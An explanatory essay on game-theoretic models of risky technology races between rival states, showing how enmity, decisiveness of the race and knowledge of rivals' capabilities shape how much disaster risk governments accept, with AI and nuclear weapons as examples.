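# How rivalry between states affects willingness to accept shared catastrophic risk in technology races

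## Rivalry, shared disaster and the choice to deploy

A technology race between states is a competition to be first to build and use a powerful technology, usually one with military value. Some of these technologies are dangerous to everyone, including the state that wins. A government can deploy early, before its scientists know how to use the technology safely, and risk an accident that harms its own people as well as the rival's. Or it can wait until its scientists know more, and perhaps lose the race.

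The first atomic bomb is the standard historical example. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper on risky technology races, recount how a group of physicists met in secret at Berkeley in the summer of 1942 to work on the bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that a nuclear reaction might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the atmosphere and destroy all complex life on Earth. His calculations turned out to be wrong, but the physicists went on worrying until the first test in July 1945, and they held the test anyway. Fear of a German bomb was part of the reason for going ahead. (That fear explains the programme better than it explains the test, since Germany had surrendered two months earlier.)

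Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would leave less time to learn how to control such a system, draw resources away from safety research, and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research. This argument rests on the premise that a developer who ignores safety can build superintelligence sooner.

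Scholars and officials disagree about how far mutual fear leads states to accept more of this risk, and about what follows if it does. Some think hostility reduces safety. Others think it justifies the risk, because a hostile rival's victory would be so bad. A third group expects the prospect of shared catastrophe to restrain even enemies, and a fourth suspects that talk of a race helps create the hostility.

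### What each side stands to lose

Two states are rivals when both want the same strategic advantage and each would be worse off if the other got it. The United States and China are rivals over AI and the semiconductors it runs on. In 2022 the American CHIPS and Science Act offered subsidies to companies that make chips in the United States and barred recipients from investing in new factories in China for the most advanced chips. The Chinese state was also putting large sums into its own chipmaking.

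Rivals differ greatly in how much they would mind losing. Stafford and colleagues imagine the United States developing a new weapon, and suggest that the United Kingdom would be unlikely to give up safety for speed in order to catch up, but Russia might. They attribute this difference to enmity (e), which is a state's loss if its rival wins divided by its loss in the shared disaster, with both losses measured relative to winning itself. A state with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a state with e = 1 finds losing as bad as the disaster. Stafford and colleagues point out that e measures desperation as much as hatred, because a state with other ways of keeping itself secure has less need to win this particular race.

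A shared disaster is an accident or loss of control that badly harms both rivals, whichever of them caused it. During the Cold War, American and Soviet early-warning systems repeatedly gave false warnings of nuclear attack, and a launch in response could have ruined both countries. An AI system that analyses intelligence could make a similar mistake by wrongly identifying an imminent attack and recommending a first strike. Many other accidents harm only the country that causes them. When the American military rushed from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people but did not harm Germany or Japan. A state has no reason to hurry to prevent an accident that would hurt only its rival, but it may have a very good reason to hurry if the rival's accident would hurt it too.

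The safety-performance trade-off is the choice between a version of a technology that is more likely to win the race and one that is less likely to cause disaster. President Eisenhower faced it when he gave American commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He wanted them to be able to stop an invasion even if they could not reach him, but he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a nuclear war that no president had ordered. Giving up safety to raise the chance of winning is called corner-cutting. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) bases its model of military technology races on the same trade-off.

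Waiting helps because the trade-off usually gets easier with time. Stafford and colleagues quote two analysts, Geist and Lohn, who expect the riskiest period to come immediately after AI makes something new possible, before users have learned where errors occur. A state that deploys straight away will be using the technology during that period.

### How much risk is worth taking

Stafford and colleagues value a safe win at 0, a loss to a rival who wins safely at −e, and the disaster at −1. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, uses payoffs that are each one higher: 1 for a success, 1 − e for a rival's success and 0 for the disaster. Adding one to every payoff doesn't change anyone's decision, so results on the two scales are comparable.

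A simple rule follows from these payoffs. Suppose a state can deploy today with a probability p of causing the disaster, and that it wins if no disaster happens. Its expected payoff from deploying is then −p. Suppose also that if it waits, the rival wins safely with probability q, and otherwise the state itself wins safely later on. Its expected payoff from waiting is −q × e. (In the paper by Stafford and colleagues the letter q has another meaning, the cost of a race that never ends.) The state gains by deploying whenever

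p < q × e

If q = 0.5, meaning a state that waits has an even chance of losing, the state will tolerate a disaster risk of up to 5% when e = 0.1 and up to 40% when e = 0.8. These numbers illustrate the rule and are not estimates of what any real government would accept.

One generous assumption in the rule is that early deployment wins the race unless it ends in disaster. New weapons often fail without causing a disaster. If this one has a 30% chance of settling the race, and a failure leaves everything as it was, the state with e = 0.8 will accept a disaster risk of at most 20%, half the earlier figure.

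The rule also assumes a careful rival. Let the rival's own deployment carry a disaster risk of r. Waiting now exposes the state to the rival's accident as well as to the rival's victory, and the condition for deploying becomes

p < q × (r + (1 − r) × e)

With r = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the limit for the very hostile state rises only from 40% to 42%, while the limit for the mildly hostile one rises from 5% to 14%. Even a state with e = 0, which does not care who wins, would accept a 10% risk of causing the disaster itself to avoid an even chance that a careless rival will deploy. In Stafford and colleagues' model, too, a state may deploy early partly to stop the other side from cutting corners. States can therefore run large risks without being very hostile to each other, if each thinks the other is reckless.

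Because e is the ratio of the harm leaders expect from the rival's victory to the harm they expect from the disaster, it can fall even if their feelings about the rival stay the same. Suppose a government puts the harm from the rival's victory at 40 units and the harm from the disaster at 50, so that e is 0.8. If new research leads it to raise its estimate of the disaster's harm to 400 units, e falls to 0.1. With q = 0.5, the risk it will tolerate drops from 40% to 5%, although it fears and detests the rival as much as before. Two bitter enemies can therefore both have a low e if they believe that the technology could kill everyone.

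Both halves of the ratio are matters of belief, and people inside one government can disagree about them, as they did in the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." They were in effect putting e close to 1, though both camps were considering the same rival and the same weapon.

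If e were higher than 1, a team would prefer the disaster to its rival's triumph. Armstrong and colleagues allow that one team might hate another that much, but they leave such cases out. Stafford and colleagues also assume that e is below 1, reasoning that the leaders of two rival states might both prefer a world dominated by the other to one in which both countries lie in ruins. This assumption is plausible when the disaster is annihilation, but less certain for an accident that both countries would survive, since some governments might well prefer a terrible accident to conquest.

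Leaders have at times run very large shared risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". Since q cannot be more than 1, a leader who knowingly accepts a one-in-three chance of disaster must have an e of at least a third. But Kennedy probably never deliberately chose that risk, since much of it came from what the Soviet Union was doing at the same time.

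### When both sides choose

The rule treats the rival's behaviour as a fixed probability. In a real race the rival is making the same calculation, and each side's best choice may depend on the other's. Game theorists deal with this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own.

Three simple games, the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt (here called the trust game), cover most cases. Glenn Snyder compared the first two as models of international politics in a 1971 article, and Jervis compared the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while each can catch a rabbit alone.

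The payoff scale can produce a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game or a game of chicken. Suppose two evenly matched states each choose whether to hold back until the technology is safe or race ahead with a risky version. If both hold back, each has an even chance of a safe win. If only one races, it has a 20% chance of causing the disaster and otherwise wins. If both race and there is no disaster, each has an even chance of coming first. When both race, the total risk stays at 20% in the prisoner's dilemma and trust game columns, because the first deployment decides the outcome. In the chicken column, racing together raises the risk to 80%.

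| What happens, seen from one state | Prisoner's dilemma (e = 0.8) | Chicken (e = 0.8) | Trust game (e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival holds back | −0.20 (best) | −0.20 (best) | −0.20 (second) |
| Both hold back | −0.40 (second) | −0.40 (second) | −0.05 (best) |
| Both race | −0.52 (third) | −0.88 (worst) | −0.24 (third) |
| It holds back, the rival races | −0.84 (worst) | −0.84 (third) | −0.28 (worst) |

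In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the rival does. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which leaves both worse off than if they had held back. Restraint is more likely when the same two players expect to meet repeatedly, with no known end. Jervis argues that each would then give up the power to defect if the other did too, which brings the situation closer to the trust game.

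In chicken, the worst outcome for each state is that both race. In each of the two equilibria, one state races and the other gives way. So each state tries to convince the other that it will not give way, for instance by committing itself in advance or by pretending not to understand the danger. This is the brinkmanship familiar from nuclear crises. These payoffs produce a game of chicken only if the technology is extremely dangerous. At e = 0.8, the risk from both states racing has to be above about 73%.

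The trust game also has two equilibria, but in this game the states either both hold back or both race. In either case, neither wants to change course alone, although both would be better off if both held back. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, similarly find that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each competing firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop.

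The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game in the table involve the same technology with the same 20% risk, and differ only in e. The game changes from one to the other at e = 0.4, where q × e equals the risk, as in the simple rule.

Hostility makes restraint harder well before that point. At e = 0.1, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 21% chance that its rival will too. At e = 0.3, the game is still a trust game and both sides still like mutual restraint best, but the state now needs to see about a 71% chance, because being the only one to hold back has become so much worse. Jervis thinks that the fear of being exploited, more than the hope of exploiting others, most strongly drives states into arms competition. He adds that being exploited does less harm between states with compatible ideologies or a common culture, and that extreme differences in values make conflict worse for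 this reason.

Officials do rank outcomes in this way, sometimes badly. Jervis reprints part of a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain. If Russia built and Britain did not, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and a good deal of money would have been spent. Its author therefore favoured building, but never considered the case in which neither country built. When that case is left out, racing looks like the better choice even in a trust game.

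The 1983 article *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international problems scholars apply them to. The tables leave out much of a real race, in which a state can watch its rival's progress, choose among several versions of the technology and change its mind later. The games are much more useful as names for patterns of incentives than as forecasts.

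### Accumulating weapons and getting there first

The best-known mathematical account of arms races describes a different kind of competition. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist, wrote equations for two states that pile up weapons in response to each other. If x and y are their levels of armament, then

dx/dt = a·y − m·x + g

dy/dt = b·x − n·y + h

The terms a and b measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's weapons, and m and n measure how much the cost of its own weapons restrains it. The terms g and h represent long-standing grievances, which push a state to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The two arsenals settle at a stable level if m × n is greater than a × b, and can grow without limit if it is smaller.

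Richardson's equations describe an arms race with no finishing line and no accidents. A state that slows down has fewer weapons than it otherwise would, but it can build more later. In a race to be first to a risky technology, falling behind at the wrong moment can mean losing for good, and the danger comes from developing or deploying the technology. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, states build up knowledge over time, which lets them compete more effectively or more safely. Waiting therefore has a value that it lacks in Richardson's equations.

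Economists' models of patent races are a closer comparison, and recent work on AI such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on them. In much of that literature, the harm is the money companies waste on research when someone else gets the patent. Stafford and colleagues study harm that also reaches the winner.

The nuclear competition was a race to build the first bomb until 1945, and then decades of accumulation with false alarms as a continuing shared risk. In Richardson's equations, which model accumulation, a larger grievance leads to more weapons, while in a race to be first, higher enmity makes a state willing to deploy the same technology at a higher risk of disaster.

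## How hostility lowers safety in a one-off race

The rule p < q × e treats deployment as a yes-or-no decision with a fixed danger. In practice a government can also choose how careful to be, for example by testing for longer or putting fewer engineers on safeguards. Either choice changes both the danger and the government's chance of coming first. Armstrong and colleagues represent the level of care as a single number and work out how low it falls when hostile teams compete.

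### One choice of safety

In their model, n teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes the disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never deploy, so their precautions make no difference. As before, a team's own safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − e, and the disaster 0.

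Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues point out that AI developers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build, so they can't tell how capable they are. Since the teams are all in the same position, they all choose the same s in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n.

To find that s, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others stay where they are. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each win it takes from a rival improves its payoff from s × (1 − e) to s, a gain of s × e. But the team was going to win 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now less safe by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

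(ε/µ) × s × e = ε/n

which gives

s = µ / (e × n)

If µ/(e × n) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n). Enmity (e) affects this risk only by making winning more valuable compared with losing. It doesn't change how much a team loses by winning unsafely.

If two bitter rivals (µ = 0.5, e = 1) both start at s = 0.5, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by two percentage points. The better chance of winning adds 0.01 to its expected payoff, while the added risk of disaster subtracts only 0.005, so both teams cut. As safety falls, winning becomes less attractive because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. At s = 0.25, the gain from a further cut has also fallen to 0.005, so the teams stop cutting. The risk of disaster is then 75%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.125, compared with 0.5 if both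 had stayed completely safe.

If e is 0.5 instead, the teams stop cutting corners at s = 0.5 and the risk is 50%. At e = 0.25 or below, neither team cuts corners.

### What the teams know about each other

States usually know something about their own programmes. If each team knows its own capability x but not anyone else's, it chooses

s = x / (e × (n − 1) + 1)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams the formula is x / (1 + e). Weak teams take the most risk. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom has to live with the danger it has accepted, while a strong team will probably win and has more reason to care whether its AI is safe.

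When all capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap between the best team and the second best, the leader and the laggard. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.4, the laggard's is 0.3 and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses s = 0.2, the laggard can overtake it only by going below s = 0.1. The laggard would then get a payoff of just under 0.1 from winning. It can get 0.1 by losing, because a rival's win at s = 0.2 is worth half of 0.2 to it. So it has no reason to overtake, and the leader can stay at 0.2. In general the leader chooses

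s = gap / e

up to a maximum of 1. The more the laggard hates to lose, the lower the leader has to go to keep it from overtaking.

The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams with µ = 0.5, averaged over their possible capabilities. The last row applies the same formulas to two teams that barely mind losing to each other.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
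|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| e = 0.1 | 0% | 70% | 19% |

Less hostility lowers risk in every column, but the size of the reduction depends on what the teams know. Halving hostility (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers risk by 25 percentage points when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, by 17 when every team knows all teams' capabilities, and by fewer than 6 when each team knows only its own.

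The middle column barely changes as enmity falls because the teams' scores get closer together. When e is 1, scores range from 0 to 0.25. When e is 0.1, they range from 0 to about 0.05, so a very small cut in safety is enough to overtake a large share of possible rivals. Each team cares less about winning, but can improve its chances with a smaller cut in safety. The 70% figure deserves little weight, though, because it depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins.

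Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging rival projects and agreeing on common aims. Another way is to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a promise by every firm to give away part of its profits if it wins. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the firms regard the donations as 40% as bad as the disaster. The paper's formula then multiplies enmity by 0.625, which would lower e from 0.8 to 0.5. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise. It would be even harder to hold a state to such a promise if it had just gained a decisive military advantage.

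### When skill matters more than risk-taking

The results above use a low value of µ and would look very different with a high one. A team that drops all its precautions raises its score by 1 point, while capabilities can differ by up to µ points. If µ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps its own. If µ is 8, dropping them all closes only an eighth of the largest possible gap in capability.

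When skill matters much more than risk-taking, even bitter rivals gain little by cutting corners. With e = 1 and no information about capabilities, two teams take no risk once µ reaches 2. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster falls from 33% at µ = 2 to 8% at µ = 4 and 2% at µ = 8. When all capabilities are public, the risk falls more slowly, from 42% to 23% and then 12% at the same values of µ.

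The last two cases differ because the danger arises under different conditions. With private information, a winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if the other team is weak too. The chance that both are weak falls as 1/µ². With public information, the danger arises whenever the two teams are close in strength, even if both are strong, and the chance of that falls only as 1/µ.

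*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* uses this reasoning to warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The formulas easily produce double-digit risks when µ is low, but two equally bitter enemies racing with private information would produce a 2% risk at µ = 8. Armstrong and colleagues do not estimate µ for AI. They say that the technology largely determines it, and that the best hope of influencing it is to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little benefit.

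### More competitors

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With no information and µ = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 75% to 90% when e = 1, and from 50% to 80% when e = 0.5. Each team now wins only a fifth of the time, so its own low safety causes a disaster less often, but cutting safety improves its chance of winning by as much as before. Halving hostility from e = 1 to e = 0.5 also helps less, lowering the risk by 25 percentage points with two teams but only 10 with five.

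The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners there, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

Most recent models of competing companies also find that competition lowers safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the winner's expected payoff from AGI is negative. Dziuda's explanation, in the UChicago News article *Competition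 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a similar race between AI laboratories, in which the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The 75% figure was chosen in advance as a scenario, so only the differences between the figures are informative. Those differences depend partly on how the model divides up the danger. If each extra laboratory adds its own fixed hazard, the laboratories may put a smaller share of their computing power into the race as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases calculated.

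These companies are not states, and their enmity comes mostly from wanting profit. But a race between two countries can have many competitors if each country's companies are also racing one another. Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors is to encourage teams to merge.

### When luck helps decide the winner

Armstrong and colleagues added a caution to the abstract of the 2016 journal version of *Racing to the Precipice*, saying that their results are a guide to safer development if they hold in more realistic models. In a peer-reviewed article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Emery-Xu and colleagues test one of the model's least realistic assumptions, that the highest score always wins.

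They keep the safety choice, the payoffs and the random capabilities, and limit the race to two states. A state's performance k is still its capability minus its safety. But performance now only tilts the odds:

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

Decisiveness, m, determines how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has a 50% chance regardless of performance. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5, 73% when m is 10 and over 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

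Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the path is clear. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could say what a little extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the Americans knew enough to forecast how long the work would take, and they began to favour speed over safety. This is suggestive evidence for the model at best, because the war had also become much worse for the Allies by then.

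It is easiest to see how decisiveness and enmity work together when two states know that they are exactly level. A small cut of ε in one state's safety raises its chance of winning by about ε × m/4. Each extra win is worth s × e, as before. The cost is ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = 2 / (m × e)

up to a maximum of 1. Doubling decisiveness therefore has the same effect on safety as doubling enmity. In the table, each figure is the risk of disaster for a pair of level states.

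| Enmity | Decisiveness of 5 | Decisiveness of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.2 | 0% | 50% |
| e = 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| e = 1 | 60% | 90% |

The states stay completely safe until e passes 0.4 when m is 5, but only until e passes 0.1 when m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern when they average over many possible gaps in capability. In their simulations of a highly decisive race, the danger can approach its maximum while enmity is still low.

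Partly reducing hostility lowers risk more in less decisive races. Reducing e from 1 to 0.5 removes 40 points of risk at m = 5 but only 10 at m = 20, where the rivals have to become almost indifferent to losing before safety recovers. Diplomacy that reduces hostility somewhat will therefore help more while the outcome still depends largely on luck, which is usually early in the race.

Adding luck to the race also removes the strangest result in the earlier table, the 70% risk between two teams with e = 0.1 who know only their own capabilities. With a decisiveness of 10, the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues derive gives complete safety for both teams. A slightly better performance no longer guarantees victory over a close rival, so teams that hardly care who wins have no reason to keep cutting safety to get ahead.

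Enmity depends on the technology as well as the rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that even bitter enemies would give up much safety to build the next fighter jet or tank first, because coming second would do them little harm.

### When the loser can cause the disaster

In the model so far, only the winner's precautions affect safety. But both sides run tests and experiments during a race, and a biological weapons laboratory can leak a pathogen whether or not its country is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also study races in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's, with the winner's weight anywhere from a half to one.

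The race becomes more dangerous as the winner's safety counts for a smaller share of the total. In the version without information, a race without luck between two bitter rivals with µ = 0.5 carries a 75% risk of catastrophe if only the winner's safety counts, and an 88% risk if both states' safety counts equally.

Hostility makes this worse because part of a state's own safety effort now protects everyone if the rival wins, and a hostile state values a safe rival victory less. A state with e = 0.1 still values that outcome at 0.9, so with equal shares it puts 95% as much weight on its own safety as before. A state with e = 1 values a safe rival victory no more than a disaster, so the weight it gives to its own safety halves.

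A hostile laggard is also more reckless than the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that, in a race without luck in which only the winner's safety counts, a laggard close behind the leader chooses 1 − e times the leader's level of safety, where e is the level of hostility. At e = 0.5 it is half as careful as the leader, and at e = 1 it takes no precautions. This recklessness is harmless if the laggard never deploys anything, but very dangerous if its tests can also cause the disaster.

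Hostility does more harm when a race is decisive and both sides' tests are dangerous than when only one of these conditions holds. A race to engineer pathogens in leaky laboratories could well meet both conditions, while a race for a weapon that is dangerous only when the winning side uses it would meet at most one.

### Whether it is dangerous to know the rival's capability

Armstrong and colleagues call information about capabilities a hazard because the teams in their model are safest when they know nothing. In a model that adds luck, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that states that don't know even their own capability are still always at least as safe as states that know only their own. But governments can hardly choose to be that ignorant, so the practical question is whether a government that knows its own capability should also want both sides to know each other's.

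States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, because both expect the leader to win, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In a race without luck, the leader chooses complete safety only if the gap in capability is at least as large as e, the level of hostility between the two states. Friendly states need only a small gap for this and bitter ones a very large gap, so learning about each other's capabilities is more likely to make enemies cut safety.

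Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate which effect is stronger for µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. Even with e this high, the race is safer if both capabilities are public when decisiveness is below 6. Above 6, it is safer if each state knows only its own capability. For the same values of µ and e, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private, so openness does not always raise the risk in very decisive races.

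Luck changes the comparison because it mainly makes states more cautious when they know they are equally capable. With e = 0.9 and no luck, two such states would drop their precautions entirely. At m = 6, the formula for equally capable states gives s = 0.37. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability is usually reckless because it believes it is probably behind, and a little luck does less to change that.

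Two Cold War cases illustrate the difference. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages. The Soviet Union had not shown that it could do this, but the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, publicly proved what Soviet engineers could do. President Eisenhower, who had not prioritised speed, gave the American satellite programme new urgency, and it launched a satellite four months later.

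Both cases fit the model's account of how states react to information, but they are much weaker evidence about safety. The missile race led states to build more missiles, which is closer to the arms accumulation Richardson described than to a race to deploy an untested technology. A failed satellite launch endangered almost nobody outside the launching country. Emery-Xu and colleagues present the cases as illustrations, and they do not measure how much caution the engineers gave up.

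Knowing how far a rival has got is also different from having its results. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories that publish every finding immediately slow down to the pace they would have agreed on, because none can get ahead. If they delay publication, some of the racing returns. Rival states seem unlikely to share military research so completely.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that restraint is harder to sustain over time when firms can hide their capabilities from each other until they deploy them. This is another argument for openness, which a one-off model cannot capture.

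### What a single choice leaves out

As Bova and colleagues note, the original model is static. Each team chooses once, at the same time as the others, so no state can slow down in response to its rival slowing down, or threaten to speed up if its rival speeds up. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this structure, and list agreements between states among the extensions they would like to make.

Both models take capability and decisiveness as given. A real government can spend more on research, steal its rival's work or decide not to enter the race, as most countries have done with nuclear weapons. It can also be wrong about decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state might cut corners even in a race it considers unpredictable, if it thinks its rival believes a small lead will decide the outcome. For this reason, they warn against exaggerating how close a technology is.

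Each state in these models is a single actor with one level of enmity and one view of the danger. In practice, officials in the same government can disagree widely about both, as they did over the hydrogen bomb. A minister who expects to lose office if the rival wins may act as if enmity were higher than it is for the country, and the engineers who understand the risk may have no say in the decision.

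The basic versions also assume that both sides feel the same enmity and that a disaster would be equally bad for both. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the second assumption by supposing that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, because democracies generally take more care to avoid casualties in war. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because its rival is less careful. The wartime evidence doesn't settle whether democracies are also more careful with dangerous technologies, so that remains a guess.

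Both models also keep e at or below 1, which leaves out any government that would prefer the disaster to defeat.

These models leave out time, which is the most important omission for a state deciding when to deploy. In them, a state gains safety by giving up performance, and this trade-off never changes. If another year of research would make the same technology both safer and more effective, a state would have to weigh the benefit of waiting against the chance that its rival deploys during that year.

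## When rivals wait for a safer version and when they do not

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, two rival states decide each period whether to deploy a technology or keep learning about it. The paper is a preliminary draft from 2022, and Fudenberg and Koh still cited that version in September 2026.

### The rules of the race

Each state's technical knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. Both states then see each other's level and simultaneously choose what to do next.

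Any state can wait or choose full deployment, which means deploying the strongest version of the technology it knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also choose partial deployment, which means using a version that is only as powerful as the level 1 technology but that the state now understands better. A state at level 1 can't do this because it has no weaker version to use.

Nuclear weapons with code locks are a real example of a safer, weaker version. The lock prevents detonation until the operator enters a code, which he receives only in a crisis. The locks make an unauthorised launch less likely, but they could also stop a commander from firing when the president wants him to.

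The full deployment risk is the chance that a full deployment causes the shared disaster. The partial deployment risk, the chance that a partial deployment causes it, is always lower. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot fail or cause the disaster, so it deploys at once and wins.

Many deployments below level 3 change nothing, and the race goes on. The weapon may not work, the target may have a good defence, or the rival may refuse to back down. Low-tech performance is the chance that a version with level 1 power settles the race, either by winning it or by causing the disaster.

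If both states deploy in the same period, the more powerful version takes effect first, and a win ends the race before the other version can do any harm. If the two versions are equally powerful, the order is random. As before, a state's payoff is 0 if it wins safely, −e if its rival wins safely and −1 if the disaster occurs.

The table uses values from one of the paper's own examples, with low-tech performance set at 14%.

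| Deployment | Causes the disaster | Wins the race | Changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 state, full | 11% | 3% | 86% |
| Level 2 state, partial | 1% | 13% | 86% |
| Level 2 state, full | 11% | 14% | 75% |

The versions in the first two rows are equally powerful. Moving from level 1 to level 2 doesn't make them any more likely to settle the race, but it turns most of the disasters into wins.

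### When tied rivals wait

Suppose both states are at level 2. If both wait, one will eventually reach level 3 and win safely. The two are equally likely to win, so waiting is worth −e/2 to each.

Now suppose that one state tries a partial deployment once and goes back to waiting if nothing happens. Let d be the partial deployment risk and L low-tech performance. The state's expected payoff is

−d + (1 − L) × (−e/2)

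This is better than −e/2 whenever

e × L > 2d

This is the earlier rule, p < q × e, with q set to one half and the benefit of deploying reduced because most deployments change nothing. If the partial risk is 1% and low-tech performance is 12%, tied rivals can wait for full safety as long as e is below about 0.17. If low-tech performance is 14%, the limit falls to about 0.14, because a more effective weapon is more tempting to use.

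The condition does not depend on how fast states learn. States in the model care only about who finishes first, not how long the race takes, and tied rivals have equal chances however slowly they learn. A real government that expected to lose office in two years might also care how long the race takes.

Above the limit, both states keep making partial deployments until something happens. Each attempt carries a risk of only 1%, but the risk accumulates over repeated attempts. With the values in the table and a 1% chance of moving up a level each period, the race has about a 7% chance of ending in disaster.

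Below the limit, waiting is an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one. With e = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, both states wait if each expects the other to wait, and the risk is zero. If each expects the other to keep deploying, both deploy, and the risk is again about 7%. A state that waits while its rival deploys is still exposed to the rival's accidents and may lose the race, so it does better to deploy as well. As in the trust game, both outcomes are equilibria, here at any e between about 0.01 and 0.14.

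When their model has more than one equilibrium, Stafford and colleagues always report the one with the lowest risk of disaster. They acknowledge that real states may fail to coordinate on it. In their calculations, the gap between the best and worst equilibria is largest where each side will hold back only if it expects the other to. Their results therefore describe how safe rivals can be when each correctly expects the other to be as careful as the situation allows. Rivals who distrust each other may do much worse, even when neither is very hostile.

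### When one state is behind

Stafford and colleagues find that whether neck-and-neck rivals cut the most corners depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. They compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly, and those far behind give up. A runner only somewhat behind can still win, but only by cutting a corner.

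The next table gives the total risk of disaster, again with low-tech performance at 14%. In the right-hand column, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. All figures assume the least risky equilibrium.

| Enmity | Tied at level 2 | One state behind |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| e = 0.15 | 7% | 3% |
| e = 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| e = 0.9 | 7% | 41% |

When e is 0.15, neither state deploys while one is behind. The only danger is that the laggard will catch up before the leader reaches level 3. This happens about half the time, and the tied states then start making partial deployments.

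At e = 0.5, the leader makes partial deployments whether or not the laggard has caught up, while the laggard waits until it has caught up. Catching up still raises the risk, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

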